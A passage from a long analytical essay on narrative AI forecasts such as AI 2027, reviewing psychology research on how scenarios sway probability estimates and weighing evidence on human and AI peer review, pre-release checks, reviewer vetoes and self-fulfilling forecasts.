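| 30% drop in American oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| North American flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Some may also have answered a different question, how likely a suspension would be if Russia invaded. But the error also appeared when people compared both statements directly. The researchers asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Of these students, 58% chose the second option. When the age belonged to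 an unrelated man, only 29% of another 90 students made the mistake. The extra detail misled a much larger share of students when it helped to explain the outcome.

Adding a motive had a similar effect on 171 students who ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman. Half of them read that he might have killed an employee, and 23% of these students thought this was more likely than that he was a drug addict. The figure was 50% among the others, who read that he might have killed the employee to keep the employee from talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that an added cause tends to raise estimates when it is believable and readers would not have thought of it themselves, and scenario writers look for such causes.

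The Istanbul result does not show which group was further from the truth. Poland was under martial law in 1982, and forecasters who saw only the suspension may have overlooked an obvious way for it to happen. If so, the added detail improved the other group's estimate.

The direction of another bias is easier to predict. Tversky and Kahneman argue that scenarios make an outcome that needs a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. A plan with many likely steps can easily fail at one of them, but no single failure makes a convincing story. AI progress could slow down because of a chip shortage, a lawsuit, a war or a disappointing training method, though each may seem unlikely on its own. If fast progress needs many things to go right, readers who judge by stories alone will underestimate the chance of delay.

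### Imagining the event

Imagining an outcome may make it seem more likely, even without a new reason to expect it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. The first experiment had 97 participants, who afterwards thought the outcome they had imagined was more likely. Earlier researchers had asked people to explain why an event might happen, which could have given them reasons to expect it. Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

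Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found the same effect when people imagined winning a contest or being arrested. They also found that homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe to it later, so imagining an event can affect decisions as well as estimates.

AI can now write stories about imagined futures for individual readers. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which a policy problem affects them. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and another, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants wrote about the problem with the AI for about six minutes, some read an expert's story on the same subject, and some used the AI to write about something unrelated.

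The researchers measured how close the problem felt to people's own lives. Writing with the AI increased this by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second, compared with reading the expert's story. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who wrote with the AI would feel closer to the problem about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 if the method made no difference.

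Effects on policy views varied much more. Compared with the expert's story, writing with the AI increased support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.16. In the science experiment, the effects were mostly among people who knew little about the subject. That is a reason to be careful with AI forecasts, because most of the public is new to AI. However, people can feel close to a problem without thinking it probable. For example, someone can vividly picture losing her job to AI and still give it a 5% chance.

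### Readers who get lost in a story

Psychologists call absorption in a story "transportation". *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) measured it with a questionnaire that asked readers, for example, whether their minds had wandered and whether they could picture the events. In the first of four experiments, 97 students read a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall.

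Afterwards, the students estimated how often people are stabbed to death in the United States and how likely such a death was at an Ohio mall. The more absorbed half gave higher estimates, and so did the more absorbed half of 274 students in the third experiment. The differences were about 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations, so a more absorbed reader would give a higher estimate than a less absorbed one roughly 60% of the time.

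This correlation does not show that absorption raised the estimates, since people who already think the world is violent may find such a story more gripping. To test this, Green and Brock ran a separate study of 50 students who had stated their beliefs five to nine weeks before reading. Those beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became. In the fourth experiment, they gave students a story about a boy and his dog stranded on an iceberg, and tried to reduce absorption by telling some students to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grader. On a seven-point scale of agreement with the story's message, these students averaged 4.65, students who read it normally averaged 4.86, and students who had not read it averaged 4.50. Absorption did change minds here, but the story's message was about loyalty and friendship, so the evidence about estimates of danger is still only a correlation.

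The second experiment is the most relevant to pre-publication review. After reading the story about the mall, 69 students circled anything in it that seemed false or made no sense. The more absorbed half circled about 4 things each, and the less absorbed half more than 10. Absorbed readers may overlook problems, or people who notice problems may stop being absorbed. If the first explanation is even partly right, a reviewer who enjoys a narrative forecast is likely to miss some of its mistakes. She might find more of them by reading a plain list of the forecast's claims instead.

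### Does it help to call a story fiction?

The Citrini memo was labelled a scenario, and AI 2027's front page describes it as a best guess. Green and Brock tested starker labels, telling some readers that a story was a factual report and others that it was fiction. In the third experiment, they told some readers that it was a doctor's dream. The label did not significantly change how absorbed people were, or what the readers as a whole believed afterwards, in any of the four experiments.

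In each of the first three experiments, about a third of readers could not correctly identify the label afterwards, even though it appeared on every page in the second and third. In the fourth, students had to state whether the story was fact or fiction before they began reading. More than 90% later remembered the label correctly, but it still made no difference.

The second experiment was small enough to miss a modest effect. Among its readers who remembered the label, those who thought the story was true gave answers closer to its message on two of four measures. In the first experiment, the only such difference was in the opposite direction, with fiction having the larger effect. A fiction label seems to give weak protection at best. But readers in these experiments weren't shown a probability. Stating that the author gives the story a 10% chance may work better than a label that only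 describes the kind of text, because it gives readers a number to use.

### Two weeks later

Readers may also remember a claim after they have forgotten that it came from a story. Appel and Richter tested this in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007) with 81 people in Cologne. Most read a 19-page kidnapping story in which characters make 16 claims about the real world, half of them false. For example, a character might say that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. The others read an unrelated story.

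Some participants rated their agreement with such statements immediately, and others two weeks later. On a nine-point scale, the false claims had weakened readers' correct beliefs by 0.34 points straight after reading and by 0.61 points after two weeks. Readers were also somewhat less certain of their answers straight after reading false claims, but their certainty had roughly returned to normal after two weeks. Appel and Richter think that readers forget the source of a claim faster than the claim itself.

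If this is right, authors should check the small facts in a narrative forecast as carefully as the plot, because readers may remember them as ordinary knowledge. But the comparison over time had only 29 readers in each group, and researchers have often failed to reproduce delayed effects of this kind, which psychologists first noticed among American soldiers who had seen army propaganda.

Appel and Richter report that later experiments failed to replicate another finding in this field. Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997) had found that a story persuaded students less when it was set at their own university, which suggested that people are more critical of stories about places they know. It would therefore be unwise to assume that people in Washington read a story about Washington more critically than others do.

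### Stories compared with plain text

A story can change people's minds and still be no more persuasive than a leaflet with the same message. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies that directly compared the two kinds of message and tested people both immediately and later, after about two months on average. The immediate tests had 2,834 participants and the later ones had 2,459. The table shows the advantage of stories in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

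| What the studies measured | Immediately | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) |
| Beliefs | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.17) | 0.11 (−0.11 to 0.34) |
| Attitudes | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.30) | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.36) |
| Intentions | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.26) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.23) |
| Behaviour | | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.28) |

An advantage of 0.14 means a reader of the story would be more persuaded than a reader of the plain text about 54 times in 100. The advantage lasted, but it did not grow significantly. This does not strictly contradict Appel and Richter, who compared a story with an unrelated story rather than with plain text. In the later tests, stories had a larger advantage in laboratories (0.36) than elsewhere (0.11), but only four studies took place in laboratories. Twelve of the 14 studies were about health, so the figures may not apply to forecasts about technology.

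The studies found no clear advantage for stories in changing beliefs, and an estimate of probability is a belief. They therefore give little reason to review a narrative forecast more strictly than a plain report that makes the same claims. They give somewhat more reason when the authors also want readers to support a policy, since stories seem to have a small advantage in changing attitudes and intentions.

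But in these experiments, every participant was given something to read. Outside a laboratory, people choose what to read or watch, and far more of them chose the story and video of AI 2027 than its technical supplements. The number of readers a story attracts probably matters more than its slightly larger effect on each of them.

### Several stories instead of one

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible, and setting limits on how probable it could be, but "highly misleading" as the main way of estimating probabilities. The war games that led the AI 2027 team to think about lie detectors fit this advice well.

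Several contrasting stories might also cancel out some of the bias that one vivid story creates. If imagining Carter's victory makes it seem more likely, and imagining Ford's does the same for his, someone who imagines both should end up closer to where she started. This only works if the stories differ on the point at issue. Both endings of AI 2027 follow the same fast progress up to late 2027, so a reader who compares them will think harder about whether humanity survives, but not about whether AI will arrive that soon. The Centre for Future Generations' set of stories, which includes one where progress plateaus, does more to widen the range of dates readers consider.

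Considering more futures does not necessarily make people better at predicting which one will happen. In *The Use of Multiple Scenarios in Sales Forecasting*, Schnaars and Topol (1987) tested whether reading several scenarios helped people predict sales, and found no improvement in accuracy. The study is a fair test of scenarios as a forecasting tool, but weaker evidence on whether they help people prepare.

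Morgan and Keith (2008) applied the research on conjunctions to climate scenarios in *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide*. They criticised basing emissions projections on detailed storylines. They argued that each added detail makes a storyline seem more probable and makes other routes to the same level of emissions harder to think of. People who study a handful of such storylines may therefore become too confident that they have covered the possibilities.

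The usual defence of storylines is that they keep assumptions consistent. Population, technology and policy affect one another, so choosing a value for each separately can produce a world that makes no sense. The Centre for Future Generations discarded many of its 512 combinations for this reason. This is a good reason to work out a storyline, but not to publish every detail. Defenders also say that nobody can give meaningful probabilities for politics and technology decades ahead, but this argument is weaker because readers will assume some probability anyway, as many did with RCP8.5.

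That pathway also suggests that Morgan and Keith's advice is not enough on its own, because people who used the pathway mostly saw an emissions curve with little story attached. A scenario still needs a stated probability even when detail is removed.

### Experiments with AI scenarios

No published experiment appears to have measured how reading AI 2027 changes people's estimates. The closest studies used other texts or asked other questions.

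*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. Each expert read one of four randomly assigned passages. Before and after reading, they rated nine statements, such as whether people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. One passage was a vivid near-future scenario from *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Another was a magazine article that did not mention AGI. The study cannot isolate the effect of telling a story, because the passages also differed in their authors and arguments, and fewer than 30 experts read each one.

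The LessWrong post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a small experiment in which participants did give probabilities. The 42 participants, all members of one online community, estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first imagined being the American president on the day that advisers report a Chinese breakthrough in AI. Imagining this crisis may have made cooperation seem more likely. If the effect is real, a story can also make people expect a response to the danger it describes, but the sample is far too small to establish that.

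Dates alone seem to have little effect. In March 2024, researchers at UC Merced told three groups of Americans that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. People who read the nearer dates were not significantly more alarmed. One of the researchers, Anil Menon, suggested that beliefs about automation may be hard to change. The texts were also short summaries of expert predictions, without characters or a plot.

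*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a survey with 24 scenarios about an invented AI product. Some participants read only how people would use the product, while others also read how it failed. Both groups estimated how likely a harmful consequence was, but the first group had to think of the consequence themselves, so the two groups were often judging different events.

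Surveying people who have already chosen to read AI 2027 would not settle the matter either, because people who seek out such material evidently differ from everyone else before they read it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a talk at Harvard about the risk of extinction from AI, the median audience member put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at between 40% and 60%. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%.

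Researchers could run a better experiment cheaply by recruiting ordinary adults and giving some of them a chapter of AI 2027, some a plain summary of the same claims, and some the chapter with the authors' probabilities at the top. Everyone would then estimate the chance that a superhuman coder would exist by the end of a given year. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the story form changes estimates, and comparing the first and third would show whether stating the probabilities corrects that effect.

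## Arguments for and against review before release

In a 2025 online discussion of AI 2027, a climate scientist proposed to Daniel Kokotajlo that authors who want wide publicity for an AI scenario should first have to persuade a group of experts, including sceptics about short timelines, to vouch for its rigour. The scientist was worried about readers' mental health, and pointed out that respectable groups had generally put their climate disaster scenarios through much more review. As a milder alternative, the experts could publish comments alongside the scenario to show less informed readers the main disagreements.

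Kokotajlo replied that his priority was to work out what the future might look like and communicate it clearly, and that he would protect readers' mental health where this didn't compromise that priority. He doubted that approval from sceptics would comfort anyone, because it would make AI 2027 harder to dismiss. He also said that Marcus had read a draft and liked it, but Marcus says he read only a small piece. Still, Kokotajlo called published critiques a good idea, and his team paid for one when it released AI 2040.

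One version of the proposal would let experts block a scenario by refusing to vouch for it, while the other would only let them publish comments, including any objections, for readers to see. The people who commented on AI 2027 before release could only advise. A good argument for giving experts one of these powers may be a poor argument for giving them the other.

The general case for review before release depends on five premises:

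1. The forecast will affect what people decide.
2. Most of its readers cannot check it.
3. Reviewers would find serious errors in it.
4. Later corrections reach too few of those readers.
5. Delay does less harm than the errors would.

The case for review before release fails if any of its premises is false. For example, if corrections reached everyone who read the original, critics could review the forecast after release.

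### Whether people will act on the forecast

Titotal objected that people were making life decisions based on AI 2027's timeline model. A defender of the forecast replied that most people were reacting too little to AI, and that saving less for a few years or delaying starting a family was a fair hedge because neither would do lasting damage if AI took longer. But some people who wait a few years can no longer have children. The defender also accepts that readers act on the forecast. If most people react too little, that is a reason to publicise good forecasts, but it doesn't help someone who has planned around the wrong date.

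The premise is false for most narrative forecasts, because hardly anyone reads them. Authors cannot always predict how many readers they will get, and the Citrini memo's authors say the reaction surprised them. But authors do know whether they are planning a publicity campaign. The climate scientist proposed a rule for heavily promoted forecasts, which would have covered AI 2027 but probably not the Citrini memo.

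### Whether readers can check it

A commenter who disagreed with Mowshowitz argued that most of AI 2027's audience had neither the expertise nor the time to examine its methods, and would see pages of serious-looking analysis and assume the authors knew what they were doing. Scott Alexander welcomed this effect, writing in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that the supplements turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution".

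Even attentive readers found it hard to tell what the research supported. One commenter reported that most people outside AI research with whom they had discussed AI 2027 were extremely surprised to hear that the models had not generated the story. Kokotajlo thought the commenter's description went too far. He said the team had written the story and the supplements in parallel for months. The forecast of computing power went straight into the plot, while the timeline model served mostly as a check. If that model had made 2027 look implausible, he said, they would have rewritten the story.

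People rely on many things they cannot check, and they can judge forecasters by their record. Kokotajlo's 2021 story, for example, is public. But even a good record, which shows that someone forecasts well in general, cannot establish that a particular piece of code works as intended.

A reviewer's approval would not entirely solve this problem, because readers cannot check the reviewers either and may trust the approval too much. Published objections are more useful to them. A reader who cannot judge whether doubling times should shrink by 10% can still learn that a physicist considers the assumption unjustified, and can read the authors' answer. The fact that readers cannot check a forecast is therefore a stronger reason to publish objections than to have reviewers advise privately or give them a veto.

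### What human reviewers find

Cowen had complained about the lack of peer review well before AI 2027. In a November 2023 column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2023), he wrote that pessimists about AI had no extensive body of peer-reviewed research like the one behind arguments about climate change. In Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles*, he later called titotal's critique a vindication of his view. The critique showed that the model had errors, but it vindicates peer review only if a journal's reviewers would probably have found them.

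AI 2027 had reviewers before release, but none of them raised the criticisms that titotal later made of its timeline model. After the critique, the team explained that it had sent the timeline supplement to everyone who received the later drafts of the story, but that almost none of them seemed to have looked at it. It had asked a few people, chiefly forecasters at the company FutureSearch, to review the timeline forecast specifically, but it wanted them to estimate the model's inputs and did not ask about its structure. The team put about 5% as much effort into the timeline model as into the story, and the commenters seem to have divided their attention similarly.

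Medical journals have tested their own reviewers by planting errors in papers. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses with the authors' permission, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. The best reviewers found five, according to the summary the team presented to the Peer Review Congress. Neither concealing the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed the average.

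For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three altered papers to 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a British medical journal. Each paper contained nine major errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had only a slight effect on how many they found.

These counts probably understate what the reviewers noticed. Richard Smith, a former BMJ editor, had used a planted-error test to argue that peer review does not work. Trisha Greenhalgh, who had been one of his reviewers without knowing that it was a test, wrote to Times Higher Education to answer him. She had listed three fatal flaws, suggested that the paper would never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted, but they never asked. Three fatal flaws are enough for an editor who only has to decide whether to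 publish, but authors who want to repair a forecast need to know about all the errors. A reviewer with a veto may therefore give less useful advice than one without it.

Using several reviewers helps. If each has a 30% chance of finding any given error, and they work independently, three of them will find

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

of the errors, and ten will find about 97%. The true figures are lower because some errors are difficult for everyone. The calculation also counts only people who read the relevant part.

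Reviewers also need access to the data and code. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on mistakes in medical research, points out that journal reviewers seldom have either and would rarely have time to use them. AI 2027's bug became obvious when titotal ran the model backwards, which someone with only the written description could not easily have done. But reviewers with the right skills can improve papers. In the randomised trial *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, adding a statistician to the usual reviewers did so.

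Comparisons of submitted clinical trial reports with their published versions show that reviewers mostly asked for small additions, such as an explanation of how the researchers had kept treatment assignments hidden. The reviewers also missed important gaps in the descriptions of methods and results.

### How often reviewers agree

NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, has twice tested whether its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2021, it gave 882 papers to two separate committees that did not know about the test. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of them. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers, so if they had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on

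2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 35%.

The committees did better than chance, but each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. In 24 cases, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes an earlier test, from 2014, that found much the same.

Disagreement was even greater about the best papers. One committee picked 29 for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were picked by both. This is partly because NeurIPS reviewers must judge how important and original a paper is, and must reject most papers. Checking a forecast only for errors is easier. But if reviewers had to decide whether a forecast was good enough to release, many of the decisions would probably depend on who the reviewers happened to be.

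The test also gives a reason to value a second opinion. One committee accepted four papers that the conference then rejected for what the organisers considered a fatal flaw. Disagreement among reviewers is a serious problem if they can veto publication, but much less of one if they only give advice, since authors can use an objection that only one reviewer raised.

Many mistakes get past both reviewers and authors. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran an AI checker on 2,500 published papers from NeurIPS and two other peer-reviewed AI venues, looking only for objective mistakes such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. It flagged an average of 4.7 per paper. People confirmed 83% of the flags in a sample, and the checker caught 60% of the mistakes that the researchers planted in a separate test. If both rates applied to all the papers, the true average would be about

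4.7 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.5.

Most of these mistakes were minor, but 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that might affect how readers interpret the work. Dynomight had guessed that peer-reviewed papers contain 10 to 100 times as many mistakes as people generally think. The count doesn't test that guess, since nobody measured what people think, and it doesn't show how many mistakes reviewers removed. But a forecast could easily pass peer review and still contain several mistakes.

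### What AI reviewers find

AI has made some kinds of checking fast and cheap. The AAAI conference gave each of 22,977 papers an AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper. Authors and committee members who answered a survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones for finding technical errors, but thought they overemphasized minor issues. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

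Other researchers have repeated the planted-error tests with AI reviewers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used 100 errors in ten psychology papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used 357 in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open models on submissions to a machine learning conference.

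| Test | Reviewers | Planted errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 people | 8 | 25% on average |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 people | 9 major ones in each of three papers | 29%, 30% and 33% on average |
| Bianchi and colleagues | AI checker built on GPT-5 | 90 | 60% |
| Litvak | 11 AI systems | 100 | 71% by the best, 30% by the worst, 93% by all together |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 12 AI systems | 177 in astrophysics, 180 in machine learning | 71% and 81% by the best in each field |
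| Alharbi | Two older open models | 145 | 12%, or 22% when told to verify the paper |

The table shows that the choice of AI system matters a great deal, but it does not prove that AI reviews better than people do, because the errors differed from test to test. The two models with the worst results also gave scores that were far too high. Their average scores were at least 7 even for papers that the conference had rejected, while the human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8 across the groups of papers. An AI's overall verdict would therefore be a poor basis for a veto, even if its list of errors is useful.

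False alarms appear manageable. Zubeldia and colleagues ran the systems on unaltered papers and found that most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. Mathematics was the main source of these false positives. Litvak did not measure false alarms, but points out that AI systems are known to report errors that do not exist.

AI could probably have caught some of AI 2027's faults before release. An inconsistency between a graph and the model behind it is an objective error of the kind these systems check for. The citation that overstated what a paper on AI training showed would have been harder to catch. In tests with planted citation errors, the system that retrieved and read the cited papers found 47% of those in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning, where the AIs seem to have better knowledge of the literature, the best systems found almost 60%.

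AI reviewers are worse at noticing what is missing. Every system Litvak tested missed the same seven errors, all of which he had created by deleting information from a paper. Several of AI 2027's problems were omissions, such as the backward test the team never ran. Authors should therefore still ask a person what they have left out.

### Whether corrections reach the same readers

Mowshowitz thought the public argument over AI 2027 was peer review working as it should, and dynomight agreed that it was valuable. In dynomight's ideal, Alice posts her ideas quickly, Bob asks questions and publishes a blunt but friendly critique, and Alice accepts some of it and explains why she rejects the rest. In dynomight's view, journals do worse because authors hide flaws in their papers to get past reviewers, and colleagues mention errors found later so gently that outsiders never notice.

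The exchange over AI 2027 came fairly close to this ideal, since titotal consulted the authors before publishing and they accepted part of the criticism. But the commenter who disagreed with Mowshowitz thought that neither the critique nor the corrected forecast would reach as many people as the original. Nobody has measured how many of the video's viewers later heard about the faults, but most of them probably didn't.

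Journals have the same difficulty. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* examined 127 reports of clinical trials and found that journals had issued corrections to 24 of them. Six of the 38 corrected errors were major and could affect a study's conclusions, and readers could not always find the corrections easily. Review before release leaves some errors to correct afterwards, so authors still need a way to reach their readers. The commenter made the related point that peer review does not prevent anyone from criticising the work later.

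Open criticism also tends to go to famous work, as the machine learning researcher who replied to dynomight complained. The researcher thought the field already worked much like dynomight's ideal and functioned worse than the rest of computer science. Lisa Wells made a similar objection to Smith's hope that the world could sort good papers from bad once everything was online. She wrote that physicists and mathematicians post papers on an open server without peer review, and that readers must know the subject to tell which are good.

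A lack of criticism matters less for an obscure narrative forecast than for an obscure scientific paper, because a forecast that nobody reads changes few decisions. An exception is a forecast that only a few powerful people read, such as a private memo to ministers, which can do a lot of damage without attracting public criticism. A famous forecast like AI 2027 does attract critics, but they respond after people have already read it. Both problems are reasons to get criticism before release, but neither requires giving critics the power to block publication.

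Authors may also write differently if they expect review. The commenter argued that researchers who seek attention online overstate their findings, while those who expect anonymous reviewers to look for flaws in their claims are more cautious. Dynomight thinks that harsh punishment for mistakes makes people defensive, but that people may get sloppy if nobody minds mistakes. Kokotajlo's team advertised payments for finding errors, which is a sensible compromise because it gives critics a reason to look for mistakes and authors less reason to hide them.

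### What a delay costs

NeurIPS took four months to review papers in 2021. The researcher who replied to dynomight said review typically takes three months for computer science conferences and two years for journals. AI 2027 came out about 33 months before the end of 2027. A four-month review would have taken 12% of that time, and a two-year review 73%. The story begins in mid-2025, so even after a four-month review, its first predictions would have been about the past.

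People who disagree about the forecast will also disagree about how much harm waiting would do. Each month of warning matters a great deal if superintelligence may arrive in 2027. If it is decades away, a two-year delay does little harm, and a false alarm may do more. Cowen and Kokotajlo therefore cannot agree on whether to wait for a journal until they settle much of what the journal would be reviewing.

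They could still agree on a short delay. A paid reviewer could have spent two weeks on 300 lines of code, and even if the forecast was exactly right, the public would have lost less than 2% of those 33 months of warning. Correcting the bug alone moved the model's median by nine months. The team was working to its own deadline, and a two-week delay would probably have been worth it.

Even two weeks may seem long for an urgent update like the one in November 2026, but an AI review takes less than a day. Someone must also be ready to start reviewing, or the wait can last much longer than the review, as it did with Browning's earthquake prediction.

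### Experts on something that has never happened

Nobody has seen superintelligence arrive, so it is unclear who counts as an expert on when it will. In a late 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers' median dates for AGI were 20 to 90 years later than 2027, depending on the definition. In a 2025 survey by AAAI, the association behind the conference, 76% of respondents thought existing approaches were unlikely to scale to AGI. A panel of typical AI researchers would probably have told Kokotajlo's team to make its dates decades later. By the team's own grading, events have since moved at about 75% of the story's pace, which fits AI 2027 much better than it fits those later dates.

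This objection is strong against letting reviewers rule on whether a forecast is plausible, but much weaker against having them check the parts on which real expertise exists. Titotal, who works on materials, used mathematics and some knowledge of how models go wrong to find the faults. Checking the Citrini memo's chain of defaults likewise required a specialist in credit markets rather than in AI.

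Mowshowitz complained that titotal held AI 2027 to the standards of physics, where people expect a model to have a strong theoretical basis or to match existing data. Few forecasts of new technology could meet that standard. But a reviewer could apply a lower one and still require that the code match the description, and that the authors test the model against past data and say which inputs they guessed. AI 2027 fell short of each requirement in at least one place, and the authors could have met them all without knowing more about the future.

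### A flawed model or none

Some people defended AI 2027 while accepting most of titotal's technical points. One of them argued, as Lifland did, that everyone has to bet on some date, so people who reject a bad model end up relying on an unstated one. The defender also doubted that the robust plans titotal recommended always exist. For example, a graduate has to choose between looking for a government job right away, which might make sense if they expect AGI within a few years, and spending a decade becoming an expert, which might be better if they expect it in 30 years.

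Critics replied that a formal model can be worse than none. The economist Paul Samuelson repeatedly predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. European politicians defended austerity with the paper *Growth in a Time of Debt*, until other economists found that one of its averages had counted only 15 of about 20 countries. In both cases, numbers gave a doubtful claim more authority than it deserved. A reader who sees Lifland's guess that each doubling will take 10% less time knows that it is a guess, but may not realise how much the simulation's date depends on it.

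Both arguments have some force, but the defence of flawed models only counts against blocking a forecast until its model is good. If a flawed model helps people decide, a corrected one should help them more, and a list of its known weaknesses would help them judge how far to trust it. One of titotal's supporters suggested using many models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving AI 2027's very little weight. Readers can only do that if both the forecast and the objections to it are public.

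### When reviewers can refuse

A veto might suppress a warning that most experts wrongly reject. Suppose reviewers consider 100 alarming forecasts, of which 10 are right. Even if they block 80% of the wrong forecasts and only 30% of the right ones, they suppress three correct warnings.

| | Blocked | Released |
|---|---|---|
| 90 wrong forecasts | 72 | 18 |
| 10 correct forecasts | 3 | 7 |

The veto prevents 72 false alarms and suppresses 3 correct warnings, so it does more good than harm only if suppressing a correct warning is less than 24 times as harmful as releasing a false one (72 ÷ 3). That may well be true for a forecast about a delivery company's share price, but it is much less likely for one about human extinction. False alarms do more harm than they first appear to, though, if they make people ignore the next warning.

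Supporters of a veto can reply that rejected authors are free to publish elsewhere, so the public still hears the warning even if the authors lose time and perhaps credibility. But this freedom also weakens the veto. Careful authors would wait for approval while careless ones published at once, so a larger share of the forecasts readers saw would be careless. Governments could prevent this by punishing people who publish without approval, but they would then have power over warnings about their own policies. The NASA director's objection to the nuclear winter study shows how officials might use that power.

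Peer review can also let errors through even when reviewers catch them. Experts questioned the IPCC's date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers, but nobody made the authors act on their comments. This is the best argument for giving someone more than an advisory role. An editor could require a written answer to every serious objection and publish the answers with the forecast, without having the power to stop its release.

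A narrow veto would be safer than a general one. Authors could agree in advance not to publish until an independent checker confirms that the code does what the text describes, the graphs come from the model, and the cited papers support the claims they are cited for. Authors with a correct but unpopular warning could meet all three conditions by fixing their mistakes. Such a checker could have stopped AI 2027's bug and its mistaken graph, but would have had no say over whether 2027 was too early.

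## What forecasters answer for when people act on a forecast

A forecast could pass every one of those checks and still do harm. An accurate account of how AI speeds up research could help a reckless developer get the same speedup. Anthropic gave this risk as one reason for redacting METR's assessment. A bad forecast can also do some good. Browning had no grounds for the date he predicted, but the scare led homeowners in a real earthquake zone to buy insurance.

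A forecast's accuracy is harder to separate from its effects when the forecast changes what it describes. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it cannot repay everyone at once. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. In an earlier paper he described the reverse, a self-defeating forecast. His example was Marx's prediction that wealth would concentrate and workers would sink into misery. The prediction encouraged workers to organise, and their unions helped to prevent that outcome.

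A forecaster can sometimes allow for such effects. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if nobody forecasts it, and every point in a published forecast prompts precautions that lower the chance by half a point. Publishing 60% would make the true chance 30%. The forecast that stays accurate after publication is the *p* for which

*p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*, so *p* = 0.4, or 40%.

Merton's bank survives if everyone believes it is safe and fails if everyone believes it is doomed. Either forecast would come true if everyone believed it, so a forecaster who cares only about accuracy cannot choose between them.

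### A smooth story with few decisions in it

AI 2027 describes itself as a prediction, not a recommendation. A footnote, quoted in a comment under *se gyges response to ai 2027*, denies any wish for a self-fulfilling prophecy and adds that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass".

Saffron Huang, who studies the effects of AI on society at Anthropic, thought a footnote was not enough. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a conversation about AI 2027, she objected that its authors advertise their forecasting credentials and then tell a story so smooth that newcomers will think the outcome is basically inevitable. She wanted them to show what drives AI progress and where people could change its direction. Although she works in the field, she found nothing in the story that she could act on.

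The turning point in AI 2027 is a committee vote on whether to slow down. Huang found this bleak, because a 6–4 vote either way decides between extinction and a golden age, and everyone else can only watch. She also complained that businesses in the story adopt AI as if nobody had to decide to. The players in the team's war games saw the consequences of their own choices, but readers don't get that experience.

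She thought the later chapters were too much like science fiction to convince newcomers. This weakens the rest of her criticism, since people are unlikely to become fatalistic because of a story they don't believe. Her interviewer suspected that newcomers would find the story compelling, and both could be right about different readers.

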